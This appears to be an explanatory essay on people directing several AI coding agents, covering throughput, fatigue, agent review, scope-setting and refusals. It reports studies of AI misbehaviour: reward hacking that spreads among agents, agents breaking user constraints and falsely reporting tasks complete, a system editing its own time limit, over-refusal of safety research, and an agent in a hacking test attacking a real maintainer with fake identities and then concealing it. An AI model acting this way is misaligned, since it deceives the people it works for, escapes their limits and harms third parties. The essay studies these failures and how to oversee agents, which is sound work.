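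Long and colleagues then built a tool to help with this. It shows which tasks depend on each other, proposes which agent should do what, and keeps a record of each session. Its dashboard flags agents that have finished, stopped or asked a question. Sixteen developers each worked on two small apps, one with the tool and one without, for up to 20 minutes per app. Each app had six tickets, each a short description of a feature to build.

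| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control of the agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Felt that interventions redirected the agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

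Throughput rose by 63%, but the differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. With only 16 people, the trial could have missed a moderate improvement in control. The tool made developers much better at noticing when an agent needed attention (fourth row), but it did not clearly make them more confident that they could fix the problem.

Some developers thought the tool left them knowing less about what their agents were doing. Without it, they had to work out what each agent was doing whenever they changed windows, which was tedious but refreshed their memory. One described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". Nine developers saw no difference in how easy the agents' output was to verify, four found it easier with the tool, and three found it easier without it.

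The trial also did not require anyone to review code, the part of the job that takes the most judgement. Long and colleagues checked only that the developers had implemented the tickets they reported as complete. A ticket took about 3.7 minutes without the tool and 2.2 minutes with it. With five minutes of review per ticket, the times would have been 8.7 and 7.2 minutes, and the tool would have raised throughput by about 20% instead of 63%. Better dashboards can cut the time agents spend waiting, but this raises a director's output less when review is more careful.

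### Does supervising agents wear people out?

A person who can keep up with five agents for an hour may not manage it all day. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers about mental fatigue from AI. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it. People who used several AI tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. Some described mental fog, headaches and slower decisions. Using AI to replace routine tasks affected workers' burnout scores but not their mental fatigue.

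The 14% is hard to interpret because it counts everyone in the survey who reported ever having had mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their cognitive capacity. Someone who once felt worn out after a long conversation with a chatbot would count, as would someone who supervises six agents every day. Respondents also had to identify the cause of their own tiredness. Those who oversee several agents may simply have more demanding jobs, and Bedard told Axios that the problem affected people whom others saw as high performers.

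*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on AI, reports that 31% of technical workers who used agents said agents increased their cognitive load, while 51% said agents reduced it. Agents may make work easier for most people but exhaust those who supervise many of them. These figures don't show whether tired directors miss more faults. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors in agents' work and compare how many errors people catch when directing two agents versus six, or in the morning versus late afternoon.

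### Can agents check one another?

If the director can read only a tenth of the work, agents could review the rest, but this could fail if agents pick up bad habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether this happens with reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

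Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write special code for particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete a task as specified. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem, or it could cheat by making its code produce the wrong answer that the test required.

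When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model. Results varied among other models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

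The record gave agents both a working method and a sign that the method was allowed. Vaid separated the two by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. When the record included a later audit that reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. The sign of permission therefore influenced agents, but most still copied the cheat even after that permission was withdrawn.

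Cheating could also start without an example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When the sentence was missing and the record was empty, only 4 of 68 team members cheated.

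A director could easily tell all the agents that code is finished when the tests pass. Suppose the agent that writes the payments product's tests mistakenly expects a refund of 500 yen to appear as 5.00. The refund agent adds a line that produces the wrong figure so that the test passes, and the agent building the nightly comparison finds that line in the shared code and copies it. The director sees five green ticks, but the agents' agreement is weak evidence that the code is correct if they all relied on the same mistake.

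Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each network of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. None of the work was labelled as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

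Warnings from honest agents helped, especially early ones. In one experiment, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 after one warning in the team chat and to two after two warnings. In another experiment, 20% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted.

These experiments probably overstate how often cheating would spread in ordinary work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every problem had a test that honest code could not pass. In a real project, most tests are correct, so agents would see many honest successes to copy.

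The same research contains good evidence that agents can check each other. In one experiment, a separate agent using the same model as the workers reviewed each submission, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. The model could therefore recognize cheats when its task was to review, even though it readily copied them while trying to finish a task. However, 59 of 172 workers cheated after seeing the cheats in the record, even though almost all of those were labelled as rejected. The reviewer would presumably have caught most of the new cheats too, but the agents' work on them would have been wasted.

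*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that separate reviewing agents blocked most cheating submissions. Asking agents to review their own code also reduced cheating, but most models still cheated sometimes. Most of the separate reviewers accepted more cheats when they could see that the code had passed its tests, which looks much like automation bias in people.

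Even the reviewers that let almost no cheats through rejected some genuine solutions. Suppose the payments agents submit 100 pieces of work, ten of them cheats, and a reviewing agent blocks nine of the cheats and wrongly rejects nine good pieces. At four minutes each, the director would take 72 minutes to check the 18 rejections, compared with 400 minutes for all 100 pieces. But one cheat would remain among the 82 accepted pieces, and people are bad at finding faults that rare.

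Both studies concern attempts to get around a test, and a reviewer can often recognize such attempts from the code alone. An honest mistake about what the shops need is harder to catch. A reviewing agent that doesn't know how the shops handle yen may overlook the same missing payments as the agent that wrote the code.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests the agents cannot see, and making sure warnings reach the team before anything is accepted. For the payments product, the director could write a few such tests, including a yen refund and a payment that times out. The director could also withhold the ordinary test results from the reviewing agent, so that it has to judge the code itself. Writing ten good tests might take an hour, but they would help check every agent's work, whereas the four minutes spent on a report help check only that report.

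## Who decides the scope of what gets built?

A director who can read only a tenth of the agents' work can still decide a great deal by choosing what the agents work on and within which limits. On this view, human judgement has moved from single actions to goals and plans. The director of the payments product doesn't need to rule on every command an agent runs, because they have already decided that shops can refund part of a payment and that no agent may touch live customer money. Those two decisions shape the product more than answering hundreds of permission prompts would.

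The main evidence for this view comes from Anthropic, whose users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission prompts. Rejecting a plan also achieves more than rejecting a single command. If a plan would have led to 60 commands, rejecting it stops all of them, including those that look harmless on their own. The director is also well placed to answer the questions a plan raises, such as whether shops need partial refunds, but may lack the technical knowledge to judge a command.

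However, like an approval rate, the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that users reject the right plans. If 30 of every 100 plans are bad, someone who rejects 39% of plans at random lets about 18 of the bad ones through. Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected plans or how good the plans were. Some users may have liked a plan but sent it back for a small change. That shows they read the plan, but it leaves most of the agent's choices in place.

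The gap between 39% and 3% may not reflect a difference in attention either, since agents may propose more bad plans than bad commands. Anthropic's test used planted commands but no planted plans, so it is unclear how many bad plans people would catch.

### Formal and real authority

Company boards and managers also approve proposals from people who know more than they do, and economists have studied how much control this approval gives them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how someone can have formal authority over a decision but little real authority.

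In the model, a manager has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate looks for a good one. At first, all the projects look alike to both of them, and some are bad enough that neither would pick one blindly. The manager learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed manager chooses the project they like best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, they propose their own favourite and the manager accepts it, because it is probably better than nothing and the manager might do worse alone. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore gets their way through the manager's ignorance with probability

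real authority of the subordinate = (1 − E) × e

This applies even if an AI agent has no wishes of its own, because its "favourite" can be the plan it tends to produce. Suppose the database agent has read all the code and understands the options 90% of the time, so e is 0.9. If the director also understands them 90% of the time, the agent's real authority is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If the director understands them only 20% of the time, the agent's real authority rises to 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, even though the director has the same right to say no.

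Directing several agents can easily produce the lower figure. When a manager has several subordinates in the model, how hard it is to stay informed depends on the total attention they need. If a director has just enough time to understand everything one agent proposes and splits that time evenly among five, E is 0.2 for each. Urgency has a similar effect, because a manager in a hurry investigates less before accepting. Aghion and Tirole note that outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only when it arrives. A director who first thinks about refunds when the refund plan arrives is in much the same position.

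Deciding little doesn't have to mean getting bad results. Let B be the value of the project the director would choose if informed, and let α be the share of that value that the agent's favourite provides on average. In the simplest version of the model, α is also the chance that the director and the agent favour the same project. Before subtracting the cost of the director's time, the director can expect

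E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

The table shows the results when e is 0.9.

| Chance that the director is informed (E) | Agent's real authority | Share of B the director gets if α = 0.9 | Share of B the director gets if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 98.1% | 94.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 90.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 84.8% | 56.0% |

With a well-suited agent, a director who understands one choice in five still gets about 85% of the best possible result. A good product is therefore weak evidence that the director decided what it should be. It may also be sensible to leave the decision to the agent. Raising E from 0.2 to 0.9 gains the director 38.5 percentage points when α is 0.5 but only 13.3 when α is 0.9, which may not justify the extra reading. However, the director has to estimate α, which is difficult for someone who seldom studies the options and so rarely discovers that a better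 one was available.

Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates as one way to measure real authority. The 39% rejection rate is such a measure. In the simplest version of their model, the manager rejects a proposal only when informed and when they prefer something else, which happens with probability E × (1 − α). A 39% rejection rate fits a director who understands 78% of plans and disagrees with half of those, but also one who understands 52% and disagrees with three quarters. The agent decides 22% of the time with the first director and 48% with the second. Any director with this rejection rate must understand at least 39% of the plans, but only because the model assumes that nobody rejects a plan without understanding it.

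They add that such counts need correcting for self-censorship, since subordinates don't propose what they expect the manager to refuse. A similar correction matters for AI agents. If the director writes in the agents' standing instructions that no plan may change the bank's records, the agents should mostly stop proposing such plans. The director then rejects fewer plans but has more influence over them.

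One part of Aghion and Tirole's model probably doesn't carry over to AI agents. Human subordinates work harder to find good projects when they expect to get their way, so a manager who knows less may get better proposals. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organization always keeps its managers somewhat overloaded. An AI agent presumably prepares its next plan just as thoroughly after a director has rejected its last three. If so, directors of AI agents have less to gain from staying ignorant than managers of people do.

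An uninformed director also has more power than the basic formula implies. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a case where some of the serious projects would lose the manager money and the subordinate can prove what they have found. The manager can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled out the losing projects. Likewise, a director who doesn't know which database design is best can reject every plan until the agent shows on the test copy that the move can be reversed. The agent still picks the design, but the director has ruled out the risk of an irreversible move.

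### The power to write the list

The subordinate in the model also decides which findings to pass on. This gives power to whoever writes the list of options, even if someone else chooses from it.

Suppose a shop wants to refund a customer but has too little money in its account with the payments product. If the director knew about these four solutions, they would rate them as follows.

| Solution | Value to the director, out of 10 |
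|---|---|
| The company advances the money and recovers it from later sales | 9 |
| The refund waits until the shop has enough money | 6 |
| The product charges the shop's bank account | 4 |
| The product refuses the refund | 2 |

The refund agent offers the last three and asks which to build. The director considers them carefully, chooses to let the refund wait, and could explain why it beats the other two. But the agent left out the best solution, the advance, which scores three points higher than the director's choice. Had the list included the advance, a director who judged the options correctly would have chosen it, even if the agent had also added ten poor ones.

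The director can always reply "none of these", but asking for more options takes time. Suppose the delay would lose one point, and the director thinks there is a one in four chance that a solution worth 9 exists, 3 points more than the best option on the list. Asking would gain 0.25 × 3, or 0.75 points on average, which is less than the delay would lose, so it is sensible to choose from the list. A delay does more harm as the deadline gets closer, which strengthens the agent's position.

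All of this can happen without the agent trying to get its way. The refund agent might leave out the advance because the company would have to set money aside for it, which code can't do. An agent that looks for solutions in the code will tend to suggest code changes. The order of the list can also affect the choice, because of anchoring.

Directors have the same power over agents, and they can use it first. If the original goal includes the sentence "customers must get their money the same day", the agent can't settle for waiting and has to find another solution. To write that sentence, the director needs to know what the shops' customers will put up with, but doesn't need to know the solution.

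### When agents build something else

Even when a director chooses the scope well, the agent may not keep to it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents from 1,639 software projects. The sessions came from developers who had published their conversations or agreed to public logging. An AI model read each full session and extracted the episodes in which a user corrected the agent or objected to its work. It then checked each episode against the conversation and discarded nearly half of the 29,896 candidates, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine failures.

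Tang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven forms. An episode could belong to more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form of failure | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | 38.3% | Turning a small database change into a full migration process |
| Misread intent | 27.0% | Building endless scrolling for a user who wanted separate pages |
| Inaccurate report | 22.6% | Reporting all ten parts of a task complete just before the feature failed |
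| Faulty code | 17.8% | Adding a test that expected the wrong year |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.6% | Blaming outdated settings for an error in the code |
| Overreach | 10.2% | Changing a slide's layout when the user had only asked about it |
| Execution error | 2.9% | Running a command that the user's system could not read |

Broken constraints, where the agent crosses a limit the user stated, are the clearest threat to a director's control over scope. Tang and colleagues attributed 74% of these episodes to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. In 44% of the episodes where the agent misread the user's intent, the user had left an important gap in the request, and the agent filled it with something plausible but unwanted. Better instructions could prevent many of these failures but would do less for a director whose instructions were already clear.

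Inaccurate reports make the other failures harder to notice. In 28% of them, the agent also broke a constraint, typically by claiming to have met a requirement it hadn't. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a director who relies on such reports has a lower E than they think. The director may believe the refund page follows their rules because the agent's summary has a tick beside each one.

Broken constraints made up 49.5% of the failures in command-line sessions, compared with 32.3% in code editor sessions. People tend to hand over broader tasks on the command line, so limits may be harder to enforce when an agent has more to do. But the two groups also used different agents for different work.

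Between February 2025 and April 2026, failures per user message fell, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. The share of broken constraints also rose within each kind of session. The rise in the share of inaccurate reports was not statistically significant within either kind alone, so it may partly reflect the growing number of command-line sessions.

Broken constraints can make up a growing share of failures even as their number falls. If failures fell from 10 to 5 per 100 messages while the share of broken constraints rose from 30% to 45%, the number of broken constraints would fall from 3 to about 2.3. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than keeping to a user's limits, because working code is easier to measure. Their data are consistent with this explanation but can't test it.

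The study counts only failures that users noticed and objected to in the conversation. It leaves out defects they didn't notice, mistakes they fixed without mentioning them, and unrequested work they accepted. If the refund agent adds a 90-day limit on refunds and the director never mentions it, the agent has decided part of the scope, but the study would not count this as a failure.

The study included an episode only if a user had objected, so its figures on how people regain control mostly leave out mistakes that agents fixed before anyone complained. Of the failures that were visibly resolved, 91.5% required the user to push back, and agents corrected only 3% themselves. The finding on damage is more informative. In about 90% of the episodes, users lost only effort and trust, and just 11 of the 16,118 caused hard-to-reverse damage to a system. Several of those 11 involved an agent doing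 something it had no permission to do, such as finalizing a release.

### How much to specify in advance

If gaps in a request let agents choose the scope, the obvious remedy is to specify more. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026) describes scientists who disagreed about how much more to specify. In their fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh observed biologists and computer scientists testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary laboratory tasks.

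The team debated whether to give the agent a minimal or a maximal prompt. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, background and ready-made helper code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" to the agent, so that its success would show little about its own ability. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt but cost more to run.

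Rachel's worry makes sense for a test, since the team wanted to know what the agent could do by itself. Telling the refund agent exactly how to handle a payment that times out would spoil such a test, but it is a good way to direct the agent. Passi and Singh point out, though, that users lose the benefit of delegating if they have to spell out every important detail, and that if they say too little, the agent may misread the goal or overlook a constraint.

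They describe users as handing over discretion as well as action. The user states a goal, the agent turns it into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can depart from the user's intention at each step. In one task, the team asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. Ryo, the lead researcher, later called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

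The scientists had set the goal and would have approved the result, but the agent had chosen the method, and they found this out only when they reviewed its steps. The same shortcut would give a wrong answer whenever the chosen fly was unusual. The nightly comparison with the bank could go wrong in the same way if the agent checked one typical shop and assumed the rest matched.

Finding such choices afterwards takes time. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading those messages would take about half an hour at the average speed for non-fiction. Deciding the method in advance can be much quicker, because the instruction can be as short as "Calculate each fly's average first", but only someone who foresees the shortcut will write it.

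Passi and Singh use "steering" to mean the work done before an agent starts. They divide it into guidance, which is instruction on how to do the work, and configuration, which sets boundaries such as limits on which folders the agent can open or how much it can spend. Setting a boundary takes less foresight than giving guidance, because a boundary also covers mistakes that nobody has thought of. For example, a director who withholds the keys to live accounts doesn't have to predict which commands would do damage with them.

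A limit on an agent works only if the agent can't change it. In 2024, Sakana AI tested a system called the AI Scientist, which ran its own experiments under a time limit. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The researchers had decided how long an experiment could run, but they had set the limit in a file that the system could edit.

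The laboratory team had unusually good reason to examine how the agents worked because it was building tests with known answers. Researchers under pressure to finish a paper might look less closely, so the fieldwork can't show how often shortcuts like the single fly go unnoticed in ordinary science.

### Setting scope in practice

Many developers set the scope as they go. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 11,579 sessions, which found that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and instead refine their requests as they see what the agent produces. Another study they cite, of 6,000 command-line sessions, found that users pushed back in 41% of turns and that only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final saved version. These users were clearly not accepting everything they got, although agents may have rewritten some of the code themselves.

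Working this way has an advantage, since people often discover what they want by seeing something they don't want. The director may not realize that a refund needs a reason attached until they try a page without one. But the agent's first version also anchors the decisions that follow.

Teams that let agents run for hours set the scope at the beginning and the end. Anthropic describes several such customers. A team at Adobe uses agents to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and its engineers review the finished changes. At Nuro, research agents work overnight to improve the company's evaluation scores and have changes ready for review by morning. These short accounts come from an article promoting the product and omit who chose the goals and how often reviewers send work back.

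At Nuro, people decide much of the scope when they choose the score an agent will try to raise. An agent working all night will make any trade-off that the score doesn't penalize. If the director of the payments product asked an agent to minimize fraud losses overnight, the best-scoring rules might delay thousands of honest payments. Adding "without delaying more than 1% of honest payments" to the request would do more to decide what gets built than any review the next morning.

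Aghion and Tirole also consider review that comes at the end, where the subordinate acts without prior approval and the manager can reverse the result at a cost. The manager intervenes only if the loss from leaving the result alone is greater than that cost. Suppose the director would have preferred a different refund page, worth $500 more to the company, but replacing the finished one would cost $800. The director keeps the agent's version, though they would have rejected the same design as a plan. If an agent can rebuild the page overnight for $50, replacing it is worthwhile. Cheap rework therefore gives real authority back to directors, provided they notice what they would have preferred.

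Sometimes a company's administrator and Anthropic, rather than the director or the agent, set most of the limits. Garner Health, another of Anthropic's customers, used a central setting to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and no longer relies on hand-compiled lists of permitted commands.

### Agreeing on a scope

The AI companies' own rules for their models also affect who sets the scope. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires an agent that acts on its own to stay within a clear scope that it shares with the user. The scope defines which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or using private data), and when the agent must pause for approval. OpenAI added this principle in September 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* compare it to the scope of work that a consultant agrees with a client.

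The agent must not leave the agreed scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. If it can't finish the task within the scope, or could do much better with a broader one, it has to ask. Any agents it delegates work to must keep to the same scope and respect later changes. OpenAI also recommends recording the scope, including the permitted tools and the maximum cost, in a form that software can check. For the payments product, such a record could let software block a purchase that exceeded the budget, whatever the agent's reasons.

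These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow them. This matters because agents do break constraints, as Tang and colleagues found in their study, although most of the agents they could identify came from other companies.

OpenAI also warns that if a scope is so narrow that users must repeatedly confirm trivial actions, they could start confirming everything automatically. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company expects models to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling the effects of their actions. An agent may therefore make many small decisions within the scope, and it may also write the first draft of the scope.

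An assistant that drafts the scope of a task can add requirements of its own. In an example from the *Model Spec*, a user asks for a business trip to London, with dates, a departure airport and a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the assistant to book everything. Before booking, the assistant proposes a scope for the user to confirm or correct. The proposal includes non-stop flights and a total budget of $4,000, neither of which the user had mentioned.

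OpenAI presents this as good behaviour, and it is better than spending $4,000 without asking. The user can change the budget with a single message, but they now have to judge whether $4,000 is too much rather than work out what the trip should cost. Someone who had expected to pay $2,500 may decide that $4,000 sounds reasonable for London. If they would have approved $6,000 just as readily, the assistant has set the budget.

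The same could happen with the 90-day limit on refunds. If the refund agent includes the limit in a draft scope, the director at least has a chance to see it before any shop depends on it. A director who knows that some shops sell dresses a year before the wedding will change the limit, but one who reads only the heading and replies "looks good" will have set a refund policy for every shop without realizing it.

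## Who refuses when something should not be built?

A scope can include something worse than a badly chosen refund limit. Suppose the head of sales at the payments company wants to add a 2% service fee to every card payment and show it to customers only on the receipt emailed after they pay. The director can refuse. If the director passes the request on, the AI model behind the agents can decline to build it. A fixed rule can also block the fee, no matter who asks for it. For example, a release check can fail whenever the amount on the checkout page differs from the amount charged to the card.

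The director, the model and the release check can all fail. The director may want the revenue, or may approve a long plan without noticing the fee in it. The model may add the fee because the request describes it as "a simpler checkout page". The release check only compares two amounts, so it would pass a page that included the fee in the total and labelled it "tax". It would also block some legitimate payments, such as one in a foreign currency whose final amount depends on the day's exchange rate. Someone would then have to decide whether to switch the check off.

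### Vague goals and dishonest results

Whether a director refuses depends partly on how they give instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a die. Each of 597 participants privately saw ten rolls and earned one US cent per point reported. Honest reporting would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting all sixes would earn 60. Some participants reported their own rolls, while the others chose instructions for a machine that reported for them.

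| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

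Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort with seeing themselves as dishonest. Turning a dial towards profit lets someone avoid spelling out the lie, as they would have to when writing "if the die shows 2, report 6". But even people who had to write out the rules were less honest than those who reported the result themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

The only way to earn more in this task was to misreport the rolls, so "maximize profit" could hardly mean anything else. A business can also raise its profits honestly, so a director who sets a revenue target is not necessarily asking an agent to cheat. But the director then has less reason to notice when the agent does.

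Directors mostly instruct agents in ordinary language. When Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, about 25% asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. They were no more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a person. Written instructions therefore don't seem to make people as dishonest as the dial did, perhaps because most people still had to describe what they wanted. An instruction like "Add a 2% fee and leave it off the checkout page" makes the director face the deception, while "Raise revenue per payment by 2%" works more like the dial because it names only the goal.

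### Replacing people who might have said no

Köbis and colleagues then gave the written instructions to AI models and to 975 people, who earned more if they complied. In the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the orders to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. In a second task, participants reported earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models carried out about 95% of the orders to cheat fully in the die task and 60% in the tax task, while people carried out only about 25% to 40% across the two tasks. When the researchers swapped the instructions meant for people and machines in the die task, the machines still complied and many people still refused.

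These results support the worry that replacing staff with agents makes a refusal less likely. A company that wanted a hidden fee used to need, say, a designer, a programmer and a tester, and any of them could object. If each had a 40% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all three would agree is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. Three agents that run on the same model aren't independent in this way, because if one accepts a request, the others probably will too.

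The 6.4% figure overstates how good a safeguard human staff are. It holds only if the company gives up after one refusal instead of passing the work to someone more willing. The people in the experiment also risked only a small payment by refusing, whereas a programmer may risk a job. Still, a programmer who objects and then builds the fee anyway has at least warned the director.

Anthropic has the same worry on a much larger scale. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it notes that people who seize power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and employees. Replacing those people with AI could remove a check, so Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to serve as a similar one. A hidden fee is far less serious, but Anthropic also expects Claude to meet the standards of a good professional, who does not deceive third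 parties on a client's behalf.

Under the constitution, Claude should be open about declining. It may keep its reasons to itself, but it should not deliver deliberately weaker work and pretend otherwise. Openness protects the director's authority as well as the customers. Many of the people who refused to cheat in the die experiment simply reported the true rolls. An agent doing the same would quietly put the fee on the checkout page, and the director would learn of it only from the finished product. After an open refusal, the director can drop the fee, show it to customers or argue for it.

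The four models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so their compliance rates may not hold for the agents that people direct now. However, newer models did not do better within the experiments. Köbis and colleagues added reminders about honesty, and GPT-4, the oldest model, responded to them most. The most effective reminder was a ban on the specific act, placed at the end of the user's instructions: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances."

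A director can also make refusal more likely by writing into every agent's instructions that customers must see each charge before they pay. This helps if an agent comes up with the hidden fee itself, or if the head of sales asks an agent for it directly. It doesn't help if the director wants the fee, because the director can leave that instruction out.

### When a model refuses too readily

Suppose instead that the director wants to offer express refunds for $1, with the price shown before the customer confirms. An agent that objects to any new charge might refuse to build this too. The company that trained the model would then, in effect, have made a decision that belonged to the director. Many other directors use the same model, so one company's excessive caution could limit what all of them build.

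Souly, Kirk and colleagues examined whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, April 2026). They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to help with the research.

Most refusals can be mistaken even when a model is fairly accurate. Suppose one request in 1,000 deserves a refusal, and a model refuses 95% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 requests, it will refuse about 11, and about ten of those refusals will be mistaken. If each mistaken refusal costs the director $20 in time, they cost $200 in total. Correctly refusing to build a hidden 2% fee could save customers $2,000 for every $100,000 they spend, so the refusals could still be worth their cost. But a director who gets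 ten mistaken refusals for every correct one will probably start treating them all as obstacles.

An agent can often avoid the problem by asking a question. "Will customers see this price before they confirm?" would settle the express refunds issue in a few seconds. Anthropic's constitution broadly supports this approach for ordinary disagreements. It treats overcaution as a real harm, and under it Claude should point out an apparent mistake while respecting the decision of the person in charge.

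A director who meets a refusal can also reword the request. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes tests in which a safe tool kept failing and a harmful one worked. Models were much more likely to use the harmful tool when it had a harmless name, such as "use_synthetic_data" instead of "use_fake_data". OpenAI's o4-mini misused such tools 15.8% of the time under the original names and 59.3% under the harmless ones. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 12.2% and 47.1%. The researchers had told the models that the consequences were the same under either name. A model this sensitive to wording could refuse a request that openly described the hidden $1 charge, yet build it if the request called it a tidier checkout page.

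### An agent that attacked a real software project

Refusing a request at the start is easier to test than refusing a bad step in the middle of a long task. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, found a failure to refuse mid-task while measuring how well agents could hack into a simulated network to retrieve protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people.

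Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

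The agent had described the people it was targeting as "personas", so it may have mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the task in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's summary of its own work, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some replays they let Mythos 5 continue the task, and in others they asked it about the situation.

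With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in all 25 replays, even with 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends somewhat on the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

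Mythos 5 often justified its belief that the maintainer was simulated with evidence that did not support it. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which is common in projects run by people. Every clearly invalid justification that Järviniemi and colleagues found favored the conclusion that let the attack continue. They suspect that training had rewarded models for finishing tasks even when this took bad reasoning, but they lacked the information about training needed to check this.

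They also ran eight models through 100 similar invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or fewer. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports a similarly large difference between models in Anthropic's own replays, where Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

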